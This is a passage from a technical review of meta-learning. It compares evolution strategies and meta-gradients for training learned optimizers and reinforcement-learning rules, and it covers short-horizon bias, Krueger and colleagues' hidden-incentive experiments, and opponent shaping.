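An evolution strategy that scores short windows has the same short-horizon bias as truncated backpropagation. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, remove the bias while still updating after every window. In a truncated evolution strategy, all the perturbed learners start each window from the same unperturbed weights. In Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), each perturbed learner continues from its own weights:

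1. Start several copies of the learner, each with a running total of zero.
2. For each copy, draw a new perturbation of the meta-parameters and train for one window.
3. Add the perturbation to that copy's running total.
4. Multiply the copy's loss in this window by its running total, average over the copies and update the meta-parameters.
5. Continue to the next window without resetting the copies or their totals.

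If $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation in window $t$ and $L_t$ is the loss there, the estimate for a whole lifetime is

$$g=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_t)\,L_t\Big].$$

The running total accounts for the effect of earlier perturbations on later losses. Later perturbations cannot affect a loss the learner has already incurred, so their contribution averages to zero and the formula can leave them out.

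The one-weight learner can again serve as a check, with two windows of one step each and a score that counts only the final loss. A truncated evolution strategy starts the second window at the unperturbed weight of 0.5 and multiplies the loss by $\epsilon_2$ alone. On average it gives −0.125, the same as backpropagating through the last step and half the true gradient of −0.25. PES multiplies the loss by $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ and gives −0.26. An evolution strategy over the whole lifetime gives −0.28, because it uses one perturbation for both steps and so smooths the score slightly differently. Vicol and colleagues prove that PES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the score smoothed with a separate perturbation for each window, and of the true gradient if the loss is quadratic.

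PES must keep separate inner weights in memory for every copy, and its running totals add noise when they cover many windows. In a test on a small language model, splitting a fixed sequence into more windows first reduced the variance and then increased it in proportion to the number of windows. The outer loop also changes the meta-parameters partway through a lifetime, so the copies carry weights learned under older settings. Small outer steps limit this error.

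Vicol and colleagues used a toy problem to separate the effects of truncation and smoothing. The inner loop takes 100 steps on a loss with two weights, and the outer loop sets the initial and final learning rates. They ran truncated backpropagation, a truncated evolution strategy and PES with windows of ten steps. They also ran exact forward differentiation, which carries derivatives through all 100 steps and does not smooth the score. All the methods started from the same point and used the same outer optimizer.

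| | Truncated | Not truncated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No smoothing** | Truncated backpropagation got stuck in a poor region | Forward differentiation got stuck in a poor region |
| **Smoothing** | The truncated evolution strategy got further, but truncation still misled it | PES found a substantially better schedule |

Neither removing truncation nor smoothing was enough on its own. If the comparison had included only truncated backpropagation and PES, readers could easily have credited the whole improvement to evolution. However, Vicol and colleagues designed the problem by hand to be hard for truncated methods, and the evolutionary methods used 100 perturbed learners at a time.

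The larger tests of persistent evolution strategies (PES) leave out backpropagation but confirm that truncated evolution strategies are biased. One test reused the MNIST network and the form of learning-rate schedule from Wu and colleagues, with lifetimes of 5,000 steps and windows of 10 or 100 steps. The truncated evolution strategy converged to a poor schedule, and PES found a good one. The same happened when the score was validation accuracy, which backpropagation cannot use because it is piecewise constant. Another test trained a learned optimizer for a network that classifies small photographs, with lifetimes of 1,000 steps and windows of four steps. PES reached lower losses than the truncated strategy and varied less between starting points.

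A simulated swimming task provides the missing comparison with complete episodes, though it has no inner loop. An evolution strategy that scored whole episodes and PES with short windows learned to swim about equally well, while the truncated evolution strategy failed. Short-sighted results from truncated backpropagation are therefore poor evidence that gradients cause the short-sightedness. The truncated evolution strategy is the right control because it truncates in the same way without backpropagating gradients.

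### Bias and variance in reinforcement learning

Truncation also affects learned reinforcement-learning rules, where the meta-gradient may need the extra term for the effect of earlier weights on the agent's data. Vuorio and colleagues measured the bias and variance that result from truncating and from including or omitting this term. In their first experiments, an agent learns which of 30 slot-machine arms pays best, and the outer loop sets one learning rate for early updates and another for later ones. When the meta-gradient covered the agent's whole lifetime but omitted the extra term, it moved the learning rates away from the local optimum even when they started nearby, and including the term fixed this.

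For lifetimes of about 80 updates, they compared each estimate with the true meta-gradient at 25 points near the optimum. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, but not at every step. The variance rose steeply, and the unbiased full-lifetime estimate's variance was several orders of magnitude higher than the one-step estimate's. This is partly because the extra term includes every episode the agent has learned from, so larger inner batches make it noisier.

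At the full lifetime, the evolution strategy had lower variance than the unbiased meta-gradient. The evolution strategy is noisy even for short lifetimes, but its variance grows more slowly with length, so it has the advantage once lifetimes are long enough. The length at which this crossover occurs also depends on the number of meta-parameters, and having only two here favored the evolution strategy.

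In the second experiment, the meta-parameters were the weights of a small neural network. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 room with two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 6,400 steps. The network took the agent's recent rewards as input and set its entropy coefficient, which determines how strongly the inner loop favours random actions. After a swap, more randomness can help the agent discover that the other object is now worth +1.

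Among the meta-gradients, window length had the largest effect. The extra term seemed to help with shorter windows but made learning very slow with longer ones. The evolution strategy learned quickly, then drifted away from a good solution and performed poorly overall. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators was good enough to train complex meta-parameters.

The evolution strategy also produced a qualitatively different pattern of entropy coefficients. Like the discount factor, this coefficient is part of the inner goal, so the agents were pursuing different mixtures of reward and randomness. But the evolution strategy had not settled on a good solution, so the difference could come from a failed search. Each setting also had only three runs. A fairer test would compare the coefficients of agents that had reached the same outer score.

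### Celo2

Learned optimizers have since come to take much less compute to train. *Celo2* reports an optimizer that took 4.5 GPU hours of outer training with PES. The outer loop updated it after every 50 inner steps, in training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, on four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. The optimizer still outperformed a well-tuned AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it had trained on.

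Celo2 also did better than VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer whose outer training took 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). On a 50,000-step image-classification run, 25 times as long as the longest run in its outer training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. VeLO's outer loop was an evolution strategy that updated only after complete training runs. However, VeLO was outer-trained to minimize final loss and Celo2 to minimize average loss, and the two also differ in architecture and training tasks. The result is therefore strong evidence for the Celo2 recipe as a whole, but it does not isolate the contribution of PES.

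Celo2 also avoids part of the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues identified. Its outer loop learns only the update rule, and the user chooses the step size and schedule, the part of the optimizer most exposed to that bias. An earlier version, Celo, learned a schedule as well, and the Celo2 paper attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to this. For Celo2's experiments on large models, the researchers tried several learning rates and used a standard schedule that rises briefly and then falls gradually to zero.

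## Comparisons on learned reinforcement-learning rules

Learned optimizers like Celo2's still descend a loss that a person wrote. A learned reinforcement-learning rule can replace the loss as well, which gives the outer loop more influence over what the agent learns to pursue. An early example, Evolved Policy Gradients (Houthooft et al., 2018), used an evolution strategy to find a rule for updating a policy, and the rule worked on simulated robot tasks similar to those it was trained on. Several later rules were trained with meta-gradients. Researchers have since trained one of these, Learned Policy Gradient, with both evolution and meta-gradients.

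### How Learned Policy Gradient works

An actor-critic agent has a policy (the actor) that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Hand-written formulas usually determine how experience changes them. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced these formulas with a recurrent network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), whose weights the outer loop sets. One inner update works like this:

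1. The agent acts for 20 steps in each of 64 copies of its environment. At every step it outputs action probabilities and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that add up to 1. The experimenters do not specify what $y$ should predict.
2. The LPG network reads each 20-step sequence backwards. Its inputs at each step are the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states.
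3. For each step the network outputs $\hat\pi$, which determines how much to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action, and $\hat y$, a target for the prediction.
4. The agent changes its weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$\Delta\phi\;\propto\;\mathbb E\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a|s)\;-\;\alpha_y\,\nabla_\phi D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\phi(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly the prediction moves towards its target. The network never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

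The outer loop adjusted the LPG network to maximise the agent's return at the end of its lifetime. Lifetimes ran from 1 million to 30 million steps, or about 780 to 23,400 updates. To save memory, the outer loop backpropagated through windows of five updates. A window covered about 0.6% of the shortest lifetime and 0.02% of the longest.

Oh and colleagues used a value function to estimate the rewards that the current policy would collect after each of these short windows. The meta-gradient could therefore account for reward later in an episode, but not for what the agent would learn in later updates.

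The outer loop trained LPG on 15 small environments, mostly grid worlds and chains of states with a delayed reward. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard hand-designed actor-critic algorithm, on most of them. It also trained agents that beat human scores on 14 of 57 Atari games, although A2C was better overall on Atari. A meta-gradient with a very short window can therefore find a rule that works on tasks very different from those it was trained on.

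With a rule like this, the discount factor is no longer a measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true value of each state from the predictions $y$ that LPG had produced with a discount factor of 0.995. The network did almost as well as a standard value prediction at 0.995, and it could also recover values for discount factors as low as 0.9, which the standard prediction could not. The predictions therefore contain information about several horizons, and the rule could use it to train an agent that is more short-sighted than its nominal discount factor suggests. An experimenter would have to examine the agents the rule produces to find out whether it does.

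### Telling the rule how much time is left

LPG has no input for the length of the agent's lifetime, so it reduces exploration on the same schedule however long the agent has to learn. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) created TA-LPG by adding two inputs, the fraction of the lifetime that has passed and the logarithm of its total length.

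An evolution strategy trained the learned rule on random grid worlds with lifetimes of different lengths. Each mirrored pair of perturbed rules trained agents on the same randomly chosen task for a full lifetime. The outer loop then compared the final returns and moved towards the better rule, regardless of the size of the difference.

Jackson and colleagues also trained the ordinary LPG with the evolution strategy, to measure the benefit of the new inputs. TA-LPG had a higher final return at every horizon on grid worlds outside the training set. In a sparse-reward world, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps LPG needed, and in a dense-reward world it kept improving after LPG had levelled off. Giving LPG a hand-designed learning-rate schedule made no significant difference.

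TA-LPG adapted to the horizon. Agents with longer lifetimes kept choosing varied actions for longer, and their weight updates were smaller and grew more slowly. At any given step, they typically earned less than agents with short lifetimes, but they ended with higher returns.

Jackson and colleagues then trained TA-LPG with the original meta-gradient method. They tested both versions on the distribution of grid worlds used in training, so poor transfer to new tasks cannot explain the results. The meta-gradient version had a lower return at every horizon, and its learning curves for different horizons were indistinguishable. The size of its updates changed over the lifetime, but in nearly the same way at every horizon.

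### Estimator or horizon

The paper concludes that meta-gradient methods could not learn temporal awareness, and also suggests that "truncated meta-optimization is insufficient for discovering long-sighted algorithms". The experiment cannot show whether the failure came from using meta-gradients or from truncation, because it scored the evolution strategy at the end of the lifetime and the meta-gradient after five updates.

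| Outer optimizer | Score after a short window | Score at the end of the lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-gradient | Lower return, no consistent adaptation to the horizon | Not tested |
| Evolution strategy | Not tested | Higher return, adapts to the horizon |

The horizon alone could produce this result. Suppose an agent can settle immediately for a return of 0.5, or explore for 100 updates with a return of 0.4 and then reach 0.9. It should settle if its lifetime is 50 updates and explore if it is 200. Taking the lifetime's length as an input can thus improve the score of a rule evaluated at the end of the lifetime. A rule evaluated five updates ahead scores better by settling in both cases, so the input doesn't help. This would also be true with an evolution strategy.

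The fraction of the lifetime elapsed could still help a short-sighted rule, because it roughly indicates how well trained the agent is. That may be why the meta-gradient version changed its updates over time without adapting to the horizon.

The outer objective in the original LPG method also includes bonuses for random actions and varied predictions, and penalties for large outputs, while the evolution strategy used only the order of the final returns. The bonus for random actions directly affects exploration, one of the behaviours where the two versions differed. The evolution strategy's comparisons also gave every task equal influence, whereas tasks with larger returns can have more influence in LPG's meta-gradient formula.

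The budget is also hard to match, because in a lifetime of 3 million steps the meta-gradient method makes about 470 outer updates while the evolution strategy makes one.

The evolution strategy also succeeded even though its gradient estimate was probably very noisy. The version of LPG that Goldie and colleagues used has about 200,000 parameters. If the 512 lifetimes that Jackson and colleagues ran in parallel formed 256 mirrored pairs, the formula $\sqrt{n/(n+P)}$ gives a correlation of less than 4% with the true gradient, even before counting noise in the returns. A poor estimate of the gradient over the full lifetime apparently worked better than the gradient of a score over a shorter horizon. The longer horizon is therefore the more likely explanation for the evolution strategy's success, though smoothing may have helped too. In the toy problem of Vicol and colleagues, neither smoothing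 nor a full horizon was enough alone.

The most useful experiment still missing is to run an evolution strategy with the same five-update window. If it also failed to adapt, truncation would be enough to explain the failure. Persistent Evolution Strategies would also be a good test, because it uses short windows without the short-horizon bias.

Both versions of TA-LPG trained agents on the same rewards, so even a clean result would be about how agents learn. Jackson and colleagues compared returns, randomness and update sizes, but did not test whether the agents pursued proxies.

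### An evolved objective that changes with time

Jackson and colleagues made the same change to Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), a rule that leaves the outer loop much less freedom. LPO modifies PPO, a hand-designed algorithm that limits how far the policy can change at each update. A small network computes a penalty for changing the policy, and an evolution strategy sets the network's weights. The network's structure ensures that the penalty is never negative and that its value and slope are both zero when the policy has not changed. Under these conditions, an idealised version of the algorithm provably converges to the optimal return. In that idealised version, the outer loop can affect how an agent reaches the optimum but not what it finally maximises.

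The version that receives the fraction of the lifetime completed learned an objective that reverses over time. Early on, the objective places no limit on raising the probability of actions that did better than expected, and it undoes large reductions in the probability of actions that did worse. At the end of the lifetime, it does the opposite. On average, it also encourages random behaviour at the start and discourages it at the end. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a shift from optimism to pessimism.

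Jackson and colleagues found this pattern by plotting the slope of the objective for different changes in probability and different results. A learned rule with few inputs is therefore easier to inspect than LPG. The rule was trained on a single simplified game, Space Invaders, and outperformed LPO and PPO on a wide range of other games and simulated robots. It often overtook PPO only towards the end of training, so a shorter test could have favoured PPO. Jackson and colleagues trained LPO only with evolution, so these results do not show whether a meta-gradient would find the same shift.

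### A broader comparison that does not cross the two

The comparison by Goldie and colleagues covers more rules, but gives each rule only one kind of outer optimizer.

| Learned rule | What it replaces | Outer optimizer | Training tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPG | The updates of the policy and critic | Meta-gradient | Grid worlds |
| LPO | The penalty on policy changes in PPO | Evolution strategy | A simulated ant, or simplified Atari games |
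| OPEN | The optimizer, with extra inputs such as training progress and inactive neurons | Evolution strategy | A simulated ant, or simplified Atari games |
| "No Features" | The optimizer, with only basic inputs | Evolution strategy | A simulated ant, or simplified Atari games |

Comparing LPG with OPEN would show little about how meta-gradients compare with evolution, because the two rules control different parts of learning and were trained on different tasks, and LPG has about 200 times as many parameters. Goldie and colleagues also trained each rule only once because training takes so much compute.

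Goldie and colleagues mainly studied what to do instead of, or after, training a network as the rule. They tried training a second network to imitate the first, fitting a formula to it, and asking a language model to propose a new algorithm in code. For LPO, the language model's algorithms scored lowest on the training tasks and highest on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, their starting point. For the version of OPEN without memory, the language model could not use the many inputs well, and many of its proposals produced errors. They did not try the language model on LPG because there was no suitable algorithm to start from. They conclude that training a network with evolution or meta-gradients is practically the only way to learn rules with many inputs.

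They cite Jackson and colleagues as showing that evolution often learns better algorithms than meta-gradients. This is fair as a practical comparison of the methods people use, but it is not evidence that an evolution strategy would find a better rule if both methods optimised the same score.

### DiscoRL

The strongest evidence for meta-gradients comes from DiscoRL, a much larger system that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. Like LPG, it uses a network to produce targets for an agent's policy and for predictions with no predefined meaning. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's reading notes on the paper, describe several additions. One set of predictions depends on the state and another on the state and the action. The agent also predicts ordinary action values and has an auxiliary policy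 prediction. The outer loop backpropagates through a window of agent updates, averaging over many agents in different environments.

The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. It reportedly reached an interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Disco57 also outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games it had not trained on, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack.

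A second rule, Disco103, was also trained on ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks. It scored about the same as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the notes' summary of the main results, including the survival game Crafter, where it reached human-level performance. Training used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

These results are strong evidence that truncated meta-gradients can find good general rules. They do not directly contradict Jackson and colleagues' result about horizons, because the notes list no input for the remaining lifetime that the rule could have adapted to. The comparison was only with hand-designed rules, so it did not test how well an evolved rule would do at the same scale.

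Evolution over complete lifetimes would have required a very large number of environment steps here. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) estimates that Disco57 needed about 34.2 billion steps to reach its best version, with agent lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. The same experience would cover at most 1,710 complete lifetimes, or 171 if all were of the maximum length. An evolution strategy with 512 lifetimes per update, as in the example above, could make at most three updates. A meta-gradient with a short window gets many more updates from the same data, which can outweigh the bias the window introduces.

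The predictions in DiscoRL make the agent's inner goal harder to identify than in LPO. They often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's future behaviour will be. Changing the later predictions also changes the current targets, so the agent must be using them to learn. But researchers still have no clear account of what each prediction represents. The agent may be using the predictions to maximise ordinary reward, or they may have changed what it pursues.

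### Newer work with DiscoRL

Gaspard tested how much of this success could be achieved with a small training budget. The experiment used DiscoRL's meta-gradient procedure on 16 artificial games, each made of random neural networks that determined the next state and the reward. Outer training took 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the estimate for Disco57, although these agents were smaller and received simpler observations. The resulting rule did better than the untrained rule on all 26 games tested. It scored below DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on all six human-designed games, and below Disco103 on five of them.

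DiscoRL's scores therefore depend heavily on factors other than the outer optimizer, though with one run Gaspard could not separate the effects of the budget and the games. The experiment also shows that a rule trained with truncated meta-gradients can still improve an agent late in its lifetime. On Acrobot, where an agent must build momentum to swing a jointed arm to a target height, almost every attempt failed after 500,000 steps. After 4 million steps, four of the five agents had learned to reach the target, even though no lifetime in outer training had been longer than a million steps.

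In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103, a meta-gradient rule, alongside OPEN, an evolved one. They trained agents with partners that were also learning, either from the experience the two shared or from a separate copy of the world. Sharing experience raised Disco103's final return by 0.70 and OPEN's by 0.17 to 0.24, while a multi-agent version of PPO did slightly worse with it.

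Disco103 and OPEN learn different parts of the learning algorithm, so the difference in their results should not be attributed to their outer loops. OPEN changes only how an agent minimizes the hand-written PPO loss, whereas Disco103 supplies the targets for learning. Luo and Li order the methods by how much of the learning algorithm is learned. The results also depended on the length of the test. On a navigation task, Disco103 was behind the PPO version after about 131,000 steps and ahead after about a million.

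## A test of whether the outer loop makes a short-sighted learner plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues came closer to measuring an inner goal than the studies of learned reinforcement-learning rules did. They built a learner that should ignore future rewards, put it in an environment where planning ahead earns more reward overall, and checked whether adding an outer loop changed its choices. They tried one outer loop based on selection and one that estimates a gradient.

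### Hidden and revealed incentives

The experiments concern learners that can influence their own future data. For example, a news recommender meant to predict what its readers will click could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change in the data that the learner itself causes "auto-induced distributional shift". Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

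An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A weak or unlucky learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive, so Krueger and colleagues made their tests simple enough that this was unlikely.

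Hiding a recommender's incentive to change its readers' tastes is different from penalising it for changing them. A recommender without the incentive may still change tastes by accident, while a penalty could give it a reason to stop readers from changing their minds, even in response to good arguments. Making the learner short-sighted seems to hide the incentive, because changing the data now can improve performance only later.

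### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In this version an agent plays against its own previous action. Write $c_t=1$ if it cooperates at step $t$ and $c_t=0$ if it defects. Its reward is

$$r_t=c_{t-1}-\tfrac12\,c_t-\tfrac12 .$$

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

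The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability $p$ of cooperating. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a discount factor of 0. When the agent acts, its previous action is already fixed, so the expected immediate reward changes with $p$ at a rate of −1/2, and the inner loop should push $p$ towards zero. Averaged over a long run, though, the reward is $p-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12=-\tfrac12(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ at a rate of +1/2. The short-sighted and far-sighted gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the agent's choices show clearly which one it has followed.

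Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect and almost never responded to the incentive to cooperate. Adding an outer loop often made them respond to it.

| Outer loop | What it scored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Defection |
| Population based training (PBT) | Reward at the last step of each interval | Often cooperation, even with one-step intervals |
| REINFORCE | Total reward over each interval | Some cooperation, but only with intervals longer than one step |

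A longer horizon is enough to explain the REINFORCE result. If the policy stays fixed for an interval of $T$ inner steps between outer updates, the total reward changes with $p$ at a rate of $(T-1)-\tfrac12T=\tfrac12T-1$. This rate is $-\tfrac12$ for one step, zero for two and positive for anything longer.

The same explanation fails for PBT, which used only the reward from a single step. Its agents also cooperated more when the intervals between rounds of selection were shorter, whereas learned optimizers became more short-sighted with shorter windows. Krueger and colleagues had expected this, because shorter intervals let selection act more often. They also give the inner loop less time to pull the agents back towards defection. Cooperation also increased with population size, which ranged from 10 to 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for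 PBT to copy.

### How a one-step score can favour cooperation

The proposed cause is that an agent's policy correlates with the state it left for itself. An agent that tends to cooperate probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to collect the benefit when PBT scores it.

Suppose half of a large population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. On any step, agents in both groups have a 9% chance of the best reward, 1/2, and a 9% chance of the worst, −1. But the cooperative agents earn 0 on 81% of steps, whereas the others earn −1/2 just as often. If PBT now ranks the agents by a single step of reward and copies the best 20% over the worst 20%, the cooperative share rises from 50% to about 61%.

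REINFORCE in its usual form would not detect this correlation from one step, because it compares different actions drawn from the same policy. The probability that the previous action was cooperation is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so the comparison measures only the immediate gain from defecting. PBT instead compares agents with different policies and different histories.

Selection can also stop defectors from taking over. Krueger and colleagues consider five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defection. There is no inner loop, and selection happens after every step. The defector earns 1/2, and PBT copies it over a cooperator. The copy then earns 1/2 by exploiting the cooperation of the agent it replaced, while the original defector earns −1/2. They describe this as a repeating cycle. But after a few more steps under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2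 while the other three agents earn 0, and selection turns the defectors back into cooperators one at a time.

Krueger and colleagues checked whether correlation alone could produce cooperation by using Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. The agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it chooses at random. If cooperation and defection were equally common at the previous step, the averages would be −1/2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. But an agent that has been cooperating mostly gets the rewards for cooperating after cooperation, and an agent that has been defecting mostly gets the rewards for defecting after defection. This can bring the two averages close together.

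In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. In the rest, it learned to defect. Some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. However, the agent always learned to defect unless the experimenters started it in the cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. The control shows that a correlation can produce cooperation in a learner that gives the future no weight, but only under favourable conditions.

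### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, context swapping, is also a stronger test of the explanation. It trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner's reward now depends on what another learner did before it:

$$r_t^{\text{self}}=c_{t-1}^{\text{other}}-\tfrac12\,c_t^{\text{self}}-\tfrac12 .$$

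Cooperating now lowers the learner's reward by 1/2 and raises a competitor's by 1. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level without an outer loop, for both PBT and REINFORCE. The Q-learning agents no longer settled on cooperation in any run. Swapping left PBT and its score unchanged, so the earlier cooperation must have depended on agents experiencing the consequences of their own actions. Swapping was least effective with ten learners and one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

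### A prediction task and a simulated recommender

A second test used supervised learning, where people usually assume that a model's predictions do not affect its data. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each at the current step is zero. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

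A second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the variance of the first number from the next step's error, so it lowers the long-run error if that variance is above 0.25. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not make this tradeoff. With PBT in the outer loop and a large population, learners often did, and context swapping again largely prevented this.

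The third experiment used a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without PBT, using the same random seeds. PBT copied the most accurate networks every ten steps and did not adjust any learning rates.

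PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of user types change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. To check whether the extra change was just a side effect of better predictions, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. PBT caused more change only above 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy it caused less.

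This comparison does not fully separate the two explanations. A learner can reach 70% accuracy by predicting well or by ending up with predictable users, so matching learners on accuracy also partly matches them on the effect being studied. The result also required the mix of users to change faster than their interests. Still, the experiment shows how a standard tuning method could increase a recommender's influence on its users without a change to the accuracy measure.

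Context swapping had no clear effect here on how much the users changed under PBT, and it made learning worse without PBT. The copies of the environment drift apart as their users change, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next.

### What the two outer loops leave untested

Because PBT passes on learned weights, it can select cooperative agents even while the inner loop pushes them towards defection. An outer loop that set only a positive learning rate and discarded the learned weights could only slow this push. The experiment therefore shows that selection overrode a short-sighted learning process, not that an outer loop created a far-sighted one. The agent also cannot plan, since it has one weight and no observations, so its cooperation is far-sighted only in its effects.

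The REINFORCE outer loop estimates a gradient from sampled rewards and does not backpropagate through the inner learning. A meta-gradient that does could behave differently in both simple tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating comes entirely through the agent's effect on its next state, so a meta-gradient without a term for that effect would leave it out. In the prediction task, the future benefit appears suddenly at 0.5, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation would not push the learner across the threshold.

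Judging by their update rules, a truncated evolution strategy should favour defection in the prisoner's dilemma with one-step windows, while Persistent Evolution Strategies should favour cooperation. They should differ because Persistent Evolution Strategies credits perturbations for their later effects, so an agent's score includes the effects of its own past. Krueger and colleagues did not test an evolution strategy.

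### Agents that shape other learners

Later work on opponent shaping replaces the past self with another learner. The outer loop trains an agent to influence what a co-player learns, often in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A short-sighted agent would defect and teach its co-player to defect too.

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) includes the comparison with backpropagation that the experiments on hidden incentives lack. The agent keeps a fixed policy while its co-player takes 50 gradient steps. The outer loop then adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total return over all 50 steps. One version of the outer loop backpropagates through the co-player's learning, and the other uses an evolution strategy with 256 perturbed policies. Both versions used the same games, score, horizon and outer step size.

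Both versions matched the best alternative strategy in 11 of 12 two-player games and did significantly better than all the alternatives in the prisoner's dilemma. A meta-gradient can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour when it covers the whole learning process. The evolution strategy needed many more inner runs per update. Balaguer and colleagues compared the two policies by their returns, so the policies could still differ in other ways.

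Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that changing the outer optimizer could change how an agent treated its opponent. Their agent, M-FOS, chooses a new policy after each of the opponent's 100 updates. They trained it with either PPO, which follows an estimated policy gradient, or a genetic algorithm. The table gives average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2.

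| Opponent | PPO: M-FOS / opponent | Genetic algorithm: M-FOS / opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner, which treats M-FOS as fixed | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.75 / −1.69 |
| LOLA, which anticipates a naive opponent's next update | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML, which starts from a meta-learned policy | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

Against LOLA, the PPO version ended close to mutual cooperation, while the genetic algorithm's version exploited its opponent. Both versions were trained to maximise their own reward, and the PPO version got less of it, so it may have cooperated because it failed to find the exploitative strategy. Against the naive learner, PPO produced the more exploitative agent. The scores the two versions were trained to maximise also differed slightly. PPO used an outer discount factor of 0.99, which gives the last of the 100 updates about 37% of the weight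 of the first, while the settings Lu and colleagues list for the genetic algorithm include no discount.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO with an evolution strategy for training M-FOS. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents move around a grid and collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. With the evolution strategy, M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode and its naive co-player earned 23.88. With PPO, they earned 7.42 and 7.28. The evolution strategy therefore produced an agent that earned less than its co-player, whereas the genetic algorithm in the simpler game produced one that exploited LOLA. Neither result supports a general link between evolution and selfish or generous agents. Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary outer loops worked in their long games, which is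 a claim about how well each method searches.

A gradient estimator can also handle long horizons without backpropagating through them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used one to train an update rule called DUOS, because backpropagating through two learners at once can make gradients explode. The outer loop adds random noise to the rule's policy changes and reinforces those that lead to higher returns over the rest of a 100-match run. By the end of a 50-match test in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS drew out this cooperation by changing its policy over time. When it instead played its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds.

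DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. The outer score helps explain the contrast. In training, Lee and colleagues scored DUOS on its own return alone when it played a naive learner, but on the average of both players' returns when it played a copy.

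## Learned reward functions as inner goals that can be read directly

Krueger and colleagues had to infer their agents' goals from behavior. An experimenter can instead read a learned reward function directly. Researchers have looked for such functions using exhaustive search, genetic programming and gradient ascent, partly in the same small simulated worlds.

### The optimal reward problem

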